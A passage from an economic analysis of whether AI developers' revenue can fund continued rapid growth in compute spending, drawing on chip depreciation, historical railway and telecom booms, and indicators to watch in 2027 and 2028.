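After four years, revenue is about 19 times its current level in the quick-adoption case and nine times in the slow one. It would have to be 52 times its current level to pay for fourfold yearly growth in compute. Quick adoption only fills the market sooner, so it doesn't solve the problem by itself. Revenue could keep up for long only if better models kept creating new uses and raising the level at which the market is full.

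The delay is also expensive because chips lose value quickly. If a data centre stands half empty for two years, its owner has to compete with new chips that offer 2.2 times the performance per dollar.

The revenue figures so far seem to contradict Kapoor and colleagues, since few businesses have ever grown as fast as Anthropic. But programmers may be unusually easy to sell to, because they can try a new tool on their own and test at once whether the code works. Hospitals, banks and government offices have to change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Forecasting sales to the rest of the economy from sales to programmers is therefore risky, though nobody knows yet how much more slowly other customers will adopt AI.

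### Why growth might continue anyway

Demand still exceeded supply in some places in 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year, even though an old chip would normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. Alphabet's cloud business, which rents out computing, increased its revenue by 82%, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). Some of these sales are to AI developers spending their investors' money, so part of the demand would disappear if investors became more cautious.

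Some buyers may also accept losses for strategic reasons. Meta's chief financial officer told analysts in October that the company expected to "continue investing aggressively", although its free cash flow was already negative. For a company like Alphabet, falling behind could endanger the search business that pays for everything else, so a money-losing investment might still be better than none. Governments may think the same way. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that America will win the AI race, though the federal government has contributed little money toward that goal.

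Strategic motives better explain why spending might stay high than why it would keep multiplying. A company can raise spending by deciding to invest all its cash flow regardless of profit, but it can do this only once, and several of the largest spenders already have.

The most persuasive reply is that progress may not need compute to grow so fast. Epoch AI doesn't expect a sudden halt even if spending stops rising, because each year's purchases still add to the existing chips. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to 20 million H100 equivalents. If spending had then stayed flat, the stock would have doubled in 2026, then grown 1.7-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, ignoring chips that wear out.

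Software progress would partly make up for slower growth in training compute. If training compute grew twofold a year instead of fivefold while software progress stayed at threefold, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of 15-fold. Measured in doublings, that is about two-thirds of the old pace. If software progress were sixfold, it would be almost three-quarters. Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models of 2026 supports this argument, since Anthropic stayed at the frontier without following the fivefold trend in every model.

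Two-thirds is probably too optimistic if chips run short in general, because a shortage of compute for experiments would slow software progress too, unless AI labour could make up for the shortage.

### What happened after earlier booms

Investors in a new technology can lose most of their money while the technology keeps spreading. British railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value over the next five years. Yet the network grew from about 2,400 miles to 6,000 in that time, because companies finished lines they had already started. Construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices. Data centres take about two years to build, so if investors lost confidence in AI, its computing capacity could also keep growing for about that long.

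The telecoms boom of the 1990s shows that investors can be right about demand and still lose. Companies laid enormous amounts of optical fibre, partly because many people believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing almost 13-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was doubling about once a year, which was still extremely fast but not nearly fast enough to fill the new fibre. Global Crossing, which had built a network under the oceans, went bankrupt in 2002 with debts of about $12 billion, and new investors bought control of it for $250 million. The fibre still worked, and its cheap capacity later helped make online video and cloud computing affordable.

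AI chips become outdated much faster than fibre, which can stay useful for decades. At the recent rate of improvement, a new chip would offer about seven times as much performance per dollar as one bought five years earlier. Buildings and power connections last longer, but chips are the largest part of the cost. Big tech companies had already spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July 2026 (Morales, 2026), and much of what that money bought will be obsolete by the early 2030s.

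A crash could still help the developers that survived it. A company that bought a nearly new data centre for a quarter of its cost would get four times as much computing for its money. This would help researchers with cash to spend, but only once. Railways and fibre were useful as soon as they were built, but the recent pace of AI progress has depended on adding more chips every year.

### Figures to watch in 2027 and 2028

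The most important figure is the frontier developers' combined revenue, because it isn't affected by customers switching between them. Based on Anthropic's third quarter and OpenAI's November rate, the two companies have combined revenue of about $117 billion a year. To pay for fourfold growth in compute without relying more on investors, they would need about $315 billion a year by late 2027 and $845 billion by late 2028. Private companies have no common standard for annualising revenue, so audited quarterly revenue will be better evidence once OpenAI goes public, which it plans to do in 2027.

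Capital budgets for 2027 will show whether the builders agree with the developers. If the four largest builders increase their spending 1.8-fold again, it will reach about $1.3 trillion. Several banks predicted $1 trillion of AI-related capital spending for 2027, about 1.35 times the four companies' 2026 plans. If chips improve at the usual rate, $1 trillion would buy only twice as much new computing as the year before.

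The developers' share of world compute will indicate how much longer they can grow faster than the total. If the share held by the five largest keeps rising by a third each year, it will be about half at the end of 2026, two-thirds at the end of 2027 and 90% at the end of 2028. If it stopped rising at, say, 60%, that would mean they had started to run into the limit early.

Rental prices for older chips could give the earliest warning of overbuilding. Performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so the rent for a given chip should fall by about a third each year when supply and demand are in balance. A smaller fall, or a rise like the one in early 2026, means that chips are still scarce. A much larger fall would mean that builders had added more capacity than customers wanted.

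The test of whether power can keep growing is how many gigawatts open on time. OpenAI's target for the end of 2027 is the easiest to check because the company has published its capacity before. UBS was worried about 30% of the capacity due to open in the United States during 2028, and the amount that opens that year will show whether it was right.
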